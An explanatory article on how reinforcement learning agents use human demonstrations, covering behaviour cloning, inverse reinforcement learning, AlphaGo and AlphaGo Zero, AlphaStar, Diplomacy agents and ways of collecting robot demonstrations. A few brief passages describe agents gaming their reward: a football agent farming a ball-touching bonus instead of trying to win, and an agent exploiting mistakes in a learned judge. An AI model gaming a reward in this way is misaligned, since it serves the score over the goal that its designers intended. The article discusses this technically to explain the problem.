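# Learning from human demonstrations and game play in reinforcement learning

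## What a demonstration gives a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a good score. The method has produced strong players of board and video games and capable robot controllers, but it needs a great many attempts and makes no progress while every attempt fails. People can often already do the task, and a recording of a person doing it can give the program a starting point from which some attempts succeed.

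### Agents, rewards and values

Suppose a robot arm has to stack one block on another, and a player of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has to move through a series of chambers, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding traps. In each task, the *agent* is the program that makes the decisions. At each step it receives an *observation*, such as a camera image of the blocks or the picture on the game screen, and chooses an *action*, such as a small movement of the gripper or a push of the joystick. Its *policy* is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. The agent also receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. The arm might get 1 when one block comes to rest on the other and 0 at all other times, while the game gives points for picking up a key.

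Rewards often arrive late, so the agent needs a way to judge an action by what follows it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the *return* as the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with each reward shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so a policy that stacks the block sooner scores slightly higher. The *value function*, V(s), is the expected return from situation s if the agent follows its current policy. In practice the agent has to learn an estimate of it. A second function, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. The *advantage* of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average in the same situation. Suppose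 the gripper holds one block directly above the other, and the policy lets go only half the time. Letting go then has a positive advantage and moving away has a negative one, and learning consists largely of shifting probability from moving away to letting go.

### Why rare rewards defeat trial and error

This works only if some attempts earn a reward. Many tasks have *sparse* rewards, which are zero almost everywhere, and *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) compares searching for them to looking for a needle in a haystack. The most natural rewards for many practical robot tasks, including block stacking, are sparse.

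In a made-up task with 20 choices, each between two options, an agent gets a reward only if all 20 choices are right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts. Until its first success, every attempt returns zero, so the agent can't tell which choices are better. An agent that starts with a policy copied from a person, and makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or about once in eight attempts. This policy still fails most of the time, but a hundred attempts now include about a dozen successes to learn from.

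Copying also increases the advantage of a correct choice. For the random agent, getting the first choice right raises the chance of success from one in 1,048,576 to one in 524,288, an advantage of about a millionth. For the copied policy, the same choice raises the chance from 0.122 to 0.135, an advantage some 14,000 times larger. Even an inaccurate copy helps. At 80% accuracy per choice, the agent succeeds about once in 87 attempts, and at 70%, about once in 1,250. The example overstates the benefit of copying in one respect, because it treats the 20 choices as independent. In most real tasks, an early mistake leads a copied policy into unfamiliar situations, where it makes more mistakes.

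In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) ran experiments on almost exactly this task, which they call the "blind cliff walk". One action moves the agent along the cliff, and the other drops it off the edge and sends it back to the start. The number of steps a standard learning method needed grew exponentially with the length of the cliff. Montezuma's Revenge has the same structure. To reach the first key, the player must get down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder, and the chance of doing all this at random is the product of the chances of doing each part. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) add that for robots, the difficulty grows exponentially with both the length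 of the task and the number of dimensions in which the robot can move.

Engineers can also address the problem by *reward shaping*, which means giving the agent extra rewards for progress along the way. The agent may then learn to collect those rewards instead of pursuing the goal. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly and never try to win. One form of shaping provably avoids this by rewarding only changes in a fixed measure of how promising a situation is, but someone still has to define that measure. A demonstration provides similar knowledge without anyone having to put it into a formula.

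### Copying, inferring the goal, and guiding the search

From here on, a *demonstration* means a recording of a person doing the task, with each observation paired with the action the person took. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the word only for a single such pair and calls the whole sequence a trajectory. It also distinguishes recordings that lack the actions, such as ordinary video, from which the agent has to work out what the person did by comparing one moment with the next.

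The plainest use of a demonstration is to copy it. *Behaviour cloning* treats the recording as a set of questions with known answers: given this observation, which action did the person take? The policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and training adjusts the network to make the person's actions more probable. In symbols, it minimises

L = −average of log π(a | o)

over the recorded pairs, where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to action a on observation o. A policy that gives the person's action a probability of 0.5 every time has a loss of 0.69; at 0.9 the loss is 0.11. Training of this kind needs no reward and no attempts by the agent, and it captures behaviour that people can show more easily than they can specify. *Physical AI* (2026) mentions how firmly to grasp a wet cup. The same survey warns that a low loss does not guarantee success once the policy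 acts for itself, since that depends on whether the recordings cover the situations it then meets.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the demonstrator's goal, expressed as a reward function that would explain their behaviour. An ordinary reinforcement learner then trains on that reward. An agent that had correctly inferred "the red block should end up on the blue one" from the block-stacking demonstrations could look for new movements when somebody moves the blocks to an unfamiliar part of the table, whereas a clone learns the demonstrated movements. The approach also suits tasks whose reward is hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, because drivers balance several aims at once and few could say how much weight they give each one.

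Inverse reinforcement learning is difficult because different goals can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell posed the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and began by characterising the infinite set of rewards for which a given policy is best. Doubling every reward does not change which policy is best, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, including the demonstrator's. An algorithm therefore needs another principle for choosing among the candidates. One common choice, which Murphy describes, is to assume that the demonstrator's attempts are random but favour high rewards, with the probability of an attempt proportional to the exponential of its total reward. An attempt worth one unit more is then about 2.7 times as likely, and the algorithm searches for the reward that makes the recorded attempts most probable. The ambiguity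 may not matter much to someone who only wants a capable agent. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Abbeel and Ng showed that an agent can imitate well by matching certain averages of the expert's behaviour, even though these averages do not identify the expert's reward.

An agent can also use a demonstration only to make rewards easier to find, without copying the person's actions or inferring the person's goal. Salimans and Chen did this with Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward is the score. They recorded one game of about 15 minutes, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes. They then started the agent's practice games near the end of the recording, where a few right actions were enough to score. Whenever at least 20% of the practice games did as well as the recording had from that point on, they moved the starting position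 back a little, until the agent was playing from the beginning. In the 20-choice task, the agent would learn the last choice first, then the last two, and so on. The number of steps grows with the square of the number of choices, so the agent would need on the order of 400 steps instead of a million.

The resulting agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the recording. It picked up extra diamonds and exploited a key that reappears after a while, a feature of the game the two researchers did not know about. It could not have done this by faithfully copying their play. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and required being able to put the game into any recorded position, which a game emulator allows but a physical robot mostly does not. The agent also coped poorly with randomness, and its average score fell to 10,000 when the researchers made the game randomly repeat the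 agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

### The usual order of work

Most projects mix these uses, in roughly the same order. People first record demonstrations, which for a robot usually means controlling it remotely (*teleoperation*). Behaviour cloning turns the recordings into a first policy. People then supervise the policy as it runs, correct its mistakes, often by taking over the controls, and add the corrections to the training data. Next the agent practises with reward. *RL Token* (2026) points out that in this step the agent can discover faster or more precise ways of working that nobody demonstrated. Finally the team tests the result, preferably under conditions absent from the demonstrations. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (Mu and Su, 2023) calls cloning followed by practice a common pattern and cites the Go program AlphaGo as an example.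 Some methods run correction and practice together. *LEROBOT* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) describes one that combines demonstrations, a learned test for success and human takeovers during practice. It can reach near-perfect success on difficult handling tasks within one to two hours of training on the real robot. Nair and colleagues found that combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning solved simulated tasks, including block stacking, that neither cloning nor reinforcement learning could solve alone.

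### Origins

The history of cloning usually starts with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN*, a paper for a 1988 conference, Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct steering curve. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Cadene and colleagues cite this work for learning from human demonstrations, but its training data included no human driving. Pomerleau named training on human driving as the next step and foresaw that a network trained only on good driving would never learn how to get back to the middle of the road.

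In the follow-up, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the network on a person's driving, with the live camera image as the input and the driver's current steering direction as the target. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer on its own at up to 20 miles per hour. To supply the missing examples of recovery, Pomerleau shifted and rotated each image in software to make 14 more in which the van appeared off-centre or at an angle, and changed the steering direction to match. He also kept a varied store of 200 images so that the network would not forget how to take a bend during a long straight stretch.

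This approach could not fix one failure. The network was trained on an ill-defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, and it drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other. It had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left. The driver had been steering by the road, but the recording did not show which feature the driver was using.

ALVINN involved no reward. In 1997, Schaal's *Learning From Demonstration* brought demonstrations into reinforcement learning and tested which part of the learner they help. In one simulated task, the agent had to swing a hanging pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so it had to pump the pendulum back and forth. An agent with a policy trained on five demonstrations could pump from the start, but it took as long to learn to balance the pendulum at the top as an agent without demonstrations. Schaal's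 explanation was that the value function has to be accurate across the whole range of situations, and a handful of successful swings covers only a few of them.

The demonstrations helped much more when the agent used them to learn how the pendulum moves and then practised in its own simulation between real attempts, of which it now needed only two or three. With the same approach, a real robot arm learned to balance a pole reliably after a single trial when given a 30-second human demonstration, compared with 10 to 20 trials without one. *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997) reports a related result for the pendulum on a robot arm. Mimicking the demonstrated motions did not work, so the robot learned a reward from the demonstration and a model of the task from its own attempts, and used both to plan its movements. This was effectively inverse reinforcement learning, though not under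 that name, three years before Ng and Russell's algorithms.

Robotics researchers have since returned to cloning on a far larger scale. *RL Token* describes cloning from large sets of demonstrations as the dominant way to train general-purpose policies for robot arms. The leading design is the *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces it to Google's RT-2 of July 2023. Google started with a model already trained on text and images. Over 17 months, workers teleoperated 13 robots through kitchen tasks, such as picking up objects and opening drawers, more than 130,000 times, and Google trained the model to predict their commands. Given an image and an instruction, RT-2 produced a short string of numbers that set the gripper's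 position, angle and opening. After each small movement, it received a new image and produced the next string. When asked to move a can of cola to Taylor Swift, the robot grabbed the can and moved it towards her photograph. She did not appear in the robot data. The model had learned to recognize her from internet data and to move a can from the workers' demonstrations.

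## Deciding whether to start from human play

Google spent 17 months collecting the robot data for RT-2, and a team facing that much work will want to know whether it needs human demonstrations at all. Games provide the clearest evidence, because researchers have trained agents for the same game with and without human play and compared the results.

### AlphaGo's three stages of training

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games, far too many to search exhaustively. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo narrowed the search with neural networks trained in three stages.

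Training began with behaviour cloning. A *policy network* learned to predict the players' moves in 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, it predicted the move correctly 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. Small gains in accuracy led to large gains in playing strength. To play out whole games quickly, the team also trained a cruder policy that was right only 24.2% of the time but chose a move in 2 microseconds instead of 3 milliseconds.

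Next, a copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ended. Training made the network more likely to repeat moves from games it won and less likely to repeat moves from games it lost, so it was now learning to win rather than to predict human moves. It beat the cloned network in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% against Pachi.

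The third stage produced a *value network*, which estimates who will win from a given position. Human games were poor training data for it. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million positions by self-play, each from a different game, and the errors were 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

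During a match, AlphaGo combines these parts in a search. It repeatedly follows a line of moves forward from the current position, and at each step takes the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and P is the probability the policy network gives the move. At the end of each line, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout by the crude policy. When time is up, it plays the move it has tried most often. On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil, which was the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board.

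The cloned network provided better values of P for the search than the self-play network did, even though the self-play network beat it in four games out of five. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The formula makes this explanation plausible. If several moves look equally good to the search and the network gives the first two probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, the search tries the second after one visit to the first. If the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.01, it visits the first about 96 times before trying the second. The value network, however, worked better when it was trained on the self-play network's games than on the cloned network's. AlphaGo therefore used the cloned network to suggest moves and a value network trained on self-play games to judge positions.

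### Go without human games

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games altogether. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, has a single network that takes in the stones on the board and puts out both move probabilities, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. It starts with random weights. For every move of a self-play game, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations and records how often the search tried each move. These frequencies, π, usually favour much stronger moves than p does. Once the game has a winner, z, training reduces

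(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large weights. The second term is the loss used in behaviour cloning, with the choices of the search in place of a person's. AlphaGo Zero thus produces its own demonstrations, and they improve as the network does, because a better network makes the search stronger. Random play is enough to start the process in Go. Two players who place stones at random still finish with a score, so the network has wins and losses to learn from on the first day.

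After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's AI processors to AlphaGo Lee's 48. The score alone is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Using a newer type of layer and merging the policy and value networks each added about 600 Elo points. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

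Two other comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the human games. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves. It played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. The human-trained network had no self-play, so this test compares pure imitation with pure self-play. AlphaGo Master is a better match because it combined AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and design with human data. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the human games may not account for the whole gap.

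The team estimated that learning without human data took only a few more hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences from professional play, but later played previously unknown variations more often. It was slow to learn "ladders", which are long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early. So for Go, human games saved little time and probably made the final program somewhat weaker.

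### StarCraft II, where random play finds almost nothing

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) estimate that there are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game involves thousands of actions. They illustrate why trial and error stalls with an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. The agent will play worse if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily. To find out that aircraft can win, it would have to execute a precise sequence over thousands of steps, which random variation is very unlikely to produce.

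AlphaStar began by cloning human play from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. This cloned policy alone ranked above 84% of human players. AlphaStar then practised against a large pool of its own earlier versions and specialised opponents, and the final version ranked above 99.8%. It continued to use human data throughout this practice. A KL penalty discouraged it from moving away from the cloned policy's action probabilities, which helped preserve human-like options. The agent also received a summary of one human player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units, and sometimes earned extra reward for following it.

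Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses of human data by adding them one at a time, in a simplified setting with one map, one matchup and ten billion training steps:

| Human data used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloning only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the cloned policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

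On this scale, a player that never acts is rated 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent is rated 418. An agent trained without human data would therefore be expected to win less than a fifth of its games against an opponent meant for beginners. Starting from human play accounts for only part of the improvement. Reinforcement learning that began from the cloned policy, without a penalty for departing from it, gained 84 points over the clone. Adding the penalty gained another 380 points, which corresponds to winning about nine games in ten against the version without it.

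In the experiment, self-play with nothing else to guide it made almost no progress at StarCraft II in ten billion steps, but this does not show that it could never learn the game from scratch. An agent called OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a team battle game of similar complexity, well without demonstrations. It still relied on human knowledge, because its designers had written detailed rewards for progress during the game.

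### Generals.io in 2026

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent without either kind of help in Generals.io, a smaller game of the same type. Two players expand their territory across a grid, mostly hidden from each other, and win by capturing the opponent's base. Straka and Schmid's 2025 agent was trained to imitate expert replays and used reward shaping, and it reached the top 25 on the public ranking. The new agent started from random weights, saw no human games and received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also ranked first in all ten weekly standings over two months of public play.

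Plain self-play at full scale did not work in Generals.io either, because the two bases are at least 17 steps apart and a random policy rarely finds the opponent's. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the bases 2 to 6 steps apart and widened the distance in five stages, moving on whenever the agent won at least 60% of test games against a random opponent. This resembles Salimans and Chen's method for Montezuma's Revenge, in which practice starts near the goal and moves back. Straka and colleagues needed no recording, since they could generate maps with the bases close together.

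They also wrote a simulator that runs at 42.8 million turns per second on one graphics processor, about 4,900 times the peak speed of the earlier one. The new agent therefore had far more practice, and it also had a different design, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of human data. The result also doesn't carry over directly to StarCraft II, where a player has far more actions to choose from than in Generals.io, which allows at most 4,761 on its largest board. It does show that a game can stop requiring human play for training once somebody builds a fast simulator and finds an easier version to start with.

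### Diplomacy, where the other players have habits

In games like Go and two-player Generals.io, where one side's gain is the other's loss, some strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent, and well-designed self-play converges towards it. In a balanced game, a player with this strategy doesn't lose on average, even to an opponent with an unfamiliar style. The agent therefore doesn't have to know how people usually play, although a trained network only approximates the strategy, and researchers have found exploitable gaps even in superhuman Go programs.

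The guarantee fails when players have to cooperate. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and need temporary alliances to make progress. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, and everyone's orders take effect at once. Suppose two players want to attack a third. One has to move a unit and the other has to order support for exactly that move. If both expect the first player to attack and the second to support, neither gains by changing alone. Game theorists call this an *equilibrium*, and the opposite arrangement is one too. An agent that learns one of them by playing with copies of itself will fail among players who use the other. Ten such choices give 1,024 combinations, and self-play may settle on any of them, while people use only a few.

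Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, tested this with DORA, an agent that learned Diplomacy without human data. In a two-player version of the game, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. They also tested it in the seven-player game with SearchBot, an agent built from human games. An agent as good as its opponents would average a seventh, or 14.3%, but both agents scored less than that when playing alone against six copies of the other. DORA scored 11.0% and SearchBot scored 1.1%.

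A second run of DORA with different random numbers gives the best evidence that its poor results came from conventions rather than general weakness. An agent from one run scored only 3.2% among six copies of the agent from the other, and 7.5% with the roles reversed. The team also trained an agent starting from networks that had learned from human games, and it scored 36.3% among six SearchBots. In their best version, they stopped training early and did not update the network that proposes moves during training after it had learned from human games.

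Starting from human play is not enough to keep an agent's conventions human. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that self-play from a cloned policy still drifted away from styles that people could work with. Their agent, Diplodocus, plans each turn with a penalty for departing from a network trained on human games. Its planning method treats players as varying in how closely they follow human habits, with some following them almost exactly and others mostly maximising their score. Diplodocus predicts the other players' moves on this basis but applies only a weak penalty to its own, so it can anticipate human conventions and still choose a better move when one is available.

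Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game Diplomacy tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts, in which each game had one agent and six anonymous humans. Two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. They note that AlphaStar was also penalized for departing from human play, but to help it explore, whereas Diplodocus needed the penalty to model its partners. Self-play succeeded in six-player poker, which is highly adversarial, so the number of players is not what determines whether an agent needs human data. The need is clearest in language, because agents that invented a way of communicating from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

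### Robot skills without task demonstrations

Self-play was practical in Go because a computer can simulate the game quickly and exactly. Robots have lacked such simulations of their tasks, but AI models have begun to supply them. 张 (2026) reports in *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley wanted a robot to wipe ink off a metal rod with a sponge. They gave OpenAI's Astra model one video of a real robot at work and access to simulation software. In less than an hour, Astra built a working simulation that included how the sponge deforms. AI agents then wrote a control program, improved it in the simulation and ran it successfully on the real robot. In one test the robot misjudged the rod's weight and knocked it over, and the researchers used a video of the failure to correct both the simulation and the program.

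Other teams let an AI agent decide what kind of training a task needs. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), the agent can write a control program, or design a reward and train a policy by reinforcement learning in simulation. It can also use either method to generate demonstrations for a policy that works from camera images. It chooses based on the task and any existing demonstrations, and the final test is on a real robot. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), the agent asks people for demonstrations when it needs them and builds simulations as it works. Cléo, reported in December 2026, trains robot skills without human demonstrations of the specific task.

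A general-purpose model can also control the arm directly. Le Fil Robotique's *À propos des politiques de manipulation à base d'agents* (2026) reports that one such system, AMP1, completed 85.6% of the tasks in a standard test without demonstrations of those tasks or training on them. The best vision-language-action model completed 49.2%. On real robots, AMP1 succeeded in 104 of 108 attempts across twelve tasks.

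These systems still depend on human data, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned from scratch. Their underlying models learned from enormous amounts of human text and images, and some were also trained on video of people handling objects. Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that Astra's training included first-person video and recordings of teleoperation. Human data now goes into training the general model rather than into each task, so many tasks can use the same data.

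### Experience or imitation first

In 2025, David Silver, lead author of both Go papers, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a general case for learning from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. Silver had already given his reasons in the AlphaGo Zero paper. Expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and even reliable data "may impose a ceiling on the performance" of a system trained on it. An agent that learns from its own experience can in principle exceed human ability and work in areas where nobody is an expert.

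Vedder expects robotics to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards. He says imitation gave language models broad knowledge but also taught them to be confidently wrong, because a confident guess resembles the right answer more than admitting ignorance does. Reinforcement learning corrected much of this by scoring outcomes. Robot developers have no equivalent of the internet to imitate, so they are still gathering data and having people correct the policies. Vedder thinks it is untenable to do this for every new task. He has "a high degree of confidence" that the solution will be to recreate real scenes in conventional physics simulators, train there and then return to the real robot.

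Silver and Vedder agree that an agent should finish by learning from its own results, but differ over how it should begin. Silver's ceiling clearly applies to an agent that only clones human play. It is much less clear that it applies to one that then practises, since AlphaGo and AlphaStar both went far beyond their cloned policies. The best evidence that starting from human play does lasting harm is AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over Master, in a game where random play was enough to get started. AlphaStar's tests favour Vedder's order for tasks where random play is not enough, though Vedder's forecast is about robots, and StarCraft II came with a perfect simulator.

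Agents learning from experience also need some measure of success. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) let agents explore Game Boy titles freely but gave them no demonstrations, instructions or game-specific rewards. Two standard self-improvement methods made the agents worse, including one in which the agent proposed its own practice tasks and judged whether it had completed them. A third method, which used curiosity to find unusual events and turned them into game guides, improved performance by up to 22% on some games but reduced it by 30% in the worst case. The tests used smaller models, so stronger ones might do better, but these agents lacked the reliable win-or-loss result that AlphaGo Zero received after every game.

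### Questions that settle a real case

A team with a simulator can measure whether random exploration ever succeeds by running an untrained policy many times. If 10,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate is very probably below 3 in 10,000. How much a low rate matters depends on how quickly the agent can make attempts. In the task with 20 two-way choices, a random agent succeeds about once in a million attempts. A simulator running 42.8 million steps per second would take about half a second on average to reach the first success, while a physical robot making one attempt a minute would take two years. With 60 choices, even the fast simulator would need about 50,000 years, so the team would have to find an easier starting point, as in Generals.io, or obtain demonstrations.

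Practice takes less human time when a program can check the attempts. A program can score a finished game of Go, and a simulator can detect whether one block is resting on another. If a person has to inspect every attempt, practice takes up time that could be spent on demonstrations, and a few dozen good demonstrations may be a better use of it. A model trained to judge attempts takes less human time but makes mistakes, and an agent that practises against it may learn to exploit them.

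An agent that must work with people may need human data even when it has a fast simulator and an automatic score. Diplomacy has both, but DORA still learned habits that worked only with copies of itself. A robot that passes objects to people, or a car that merges into traffic, has the same problem, because the people around it already have conventions and won't learn new ones for it. For such tasks, a team should use human data during practice as well as at the start, and test the agent with people it has not trained with.

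## Collecting demonstrations for robots

Demonstrations need to show actions the robot can perform. People have five-fingered hands that feel what they touch, while many robot arms end in a gripper with two parallel fingers. If a person demonstrates a task by operating the robot, the data fits the robot, but a robot is in use for every hour of recording. Demonstrating with a handheld tool or bare hands is faster, but the team must then account for the differences between human and robot.

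### Working through the robot

In teleoperation, the operator may use a virtual-reality handset, a spacemouse (a knob that sets the gripper's speed and direction) or a leader arm (an arm whose joint angles the robot's arm copies). The recording contains the robot's own camera images, its joint positions and the commands it received, so it needs little conversion. *YUBI* (2026) points out that teleoperation requires a robot at every recording station and often a trained operator.

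The operator usually can't feel what the gripper touches and has to judge contact by eye. In *FOMI* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), three people with no robot experience tried to pick up fragile chips without breaking them. They succeeded in 2 of 94 attempts with a virtual-reality controller, 58 of 128 with a leader arm, and 198 of 226 with a handheld gripper whose scissor-like handles pass contact forces to the operator's fingers.

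An operator can also guide the robot's arm through the task by hand, which roboticists call *kinesthetic teaching*. The operator then feels contact forces and joint limits. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) notes that the method takes considerable effort and is difficult with heavy or mobile robots.

When a person guides a robot arm by hand, the robot records where the arm went but not the commands that would take it there, because its motors weren't driving it. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, recovered the commands by resetting the scene and making the robot replay the motion. At each moment, they computed the action as the difference between the recorded position and the robot's current one. The replay also produced camera images without a human hand in the way. The method fails when the robot has to press on something. To push down the pump of a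 sanitizer bottle, the controller needs a target beyond the point where the pump resists, but the recording contains only the position the arm reached.

Li and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations per method, all from one person. The hand-guided data gave the best results for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but did worse than teleoperation on the sanitizer task. Twelve people who tried the methods needed less practice with hand guiding and found it less frustrating, yet most would choose teleoperation for a large dataset. Mixing the two may be a good compromise. On the glass task, 100 mixed demonstrations gave 75% success, compared with 70% for 100 hand-guided ones, but this is a difference of only one attempt out of 20. Teleoperation alone can also be good enough. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) reports that a joystick worked very well for simple grasps from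 above.

### Handheld grippers

A handheld gripper lets a person demonstrate a task without a robot. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 3D-printed gripper with a trigger and a wide-angle camera, a design that many later devices follow. The gripper's parts cost $73, and the camera and accessories cost $298. Software works out the gripper's path from the video and the camera's motion sensor, and uses printed markers to measure how far the fingers are open. The recording contains no robot joint positions. According to *TacUMI* (2026), standard devices of this kind don't capture touch or contact forces either.

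Chi and colleagues put the same fingers and camera on the robot's wrist, so its view nearly matches the handheld camera's. They also describe each movement relative to the gripper's current position. A policy trained this way put a cup on its saucer correctly in 20 of 20 attempts, while one trained on positions measured from the robot's base succeeded in 5, probably because of calibration errors. Robots also have delays that a handheld recording lacks, so the software measures these delays and sends commands early. Without this correction, success at tossing objects into bins fell from 87.5% to 57.5%.

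A person can easily move the gripper in ways the robot's arm can't. Chi and colleagues filter out recordings of these movements afterwards, whereas *RUMI* (2026) shows a virtual robot in the operator's headset, so the operator notices impossible poses while recording.

Handheld recording is faster than teleoperation, but each demonstration may improve a policy less. In a study by Shen and colleagues, operators across four tasks made 17.8 successful demonstrations per ten minutes with a handheld device and 8.4 when using it to teleoperate a robot. The team then *fine-tuned* a pretrained policy, which means they continued its training on the new data. With 25 teleoperated demonstrations per task, the policy succeeded 70.5% of the time. With handheld demonstrations, it succeeded 42.0% of the time from 25, 59.1% from 50 and 78.4% from 100. Half an hour of active recording yields about 25 teleoperated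 or 50 handheld demonstrations, so teleoperation led to a higher success rate for the same recording time.

The handheld method has a clearer advantage when a team has few robots or wants to record in many places. It also works for some tasks where ordinary teleoperation fails. In *Contact Imitation Interface* (2026), an operator using teleoperation recorded no successful demonstrations of picking up a coin in 15 minutes, while the same operator with a wearable device worked at 70% of bare-handed speed.

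### Turning everyday video into robot actions

Ordinary video of people using their hands is plentiful, but it contains no robot actions, forces or joint positions. Once the hand's movements are known, converting them into actions for a two-fingered gripper can be simple. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes 65,400 first-person recordings from more than 600 people, with labels for the position of each hand and the angles of 22 finger joints. The conversion keeps the path of each hand and reduces the 22 angles to one number, how far the gripper is open.

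To produce demonstrations for a robot hand with several fingers, *Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues, 2026) starts from video taken with a single ordinary camera. One model tracks the person's hand, and another reconstructs the object in 3D from one frame. The method then estimates the object's position in each remaining frame, keeping its shape fixed and favouring positions close to the one in the previous frame. Finally, it scales the object's movement to match the hand.

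This gives a 3D record of a human hand moving an object, but no robot commands. To find these commands, the method tries many variations of the robot hand's movements in a physics simulator and favours those that make the simulated object follow the path from the video. Errors in the first frame often leave the hand without a proper grip, so Paliwal and colleagues hold the simulated object in place at the start while the hand adjusts. They also penalise missed pick-ups and put-downs, and push the object at random so that the search favours firm grips.

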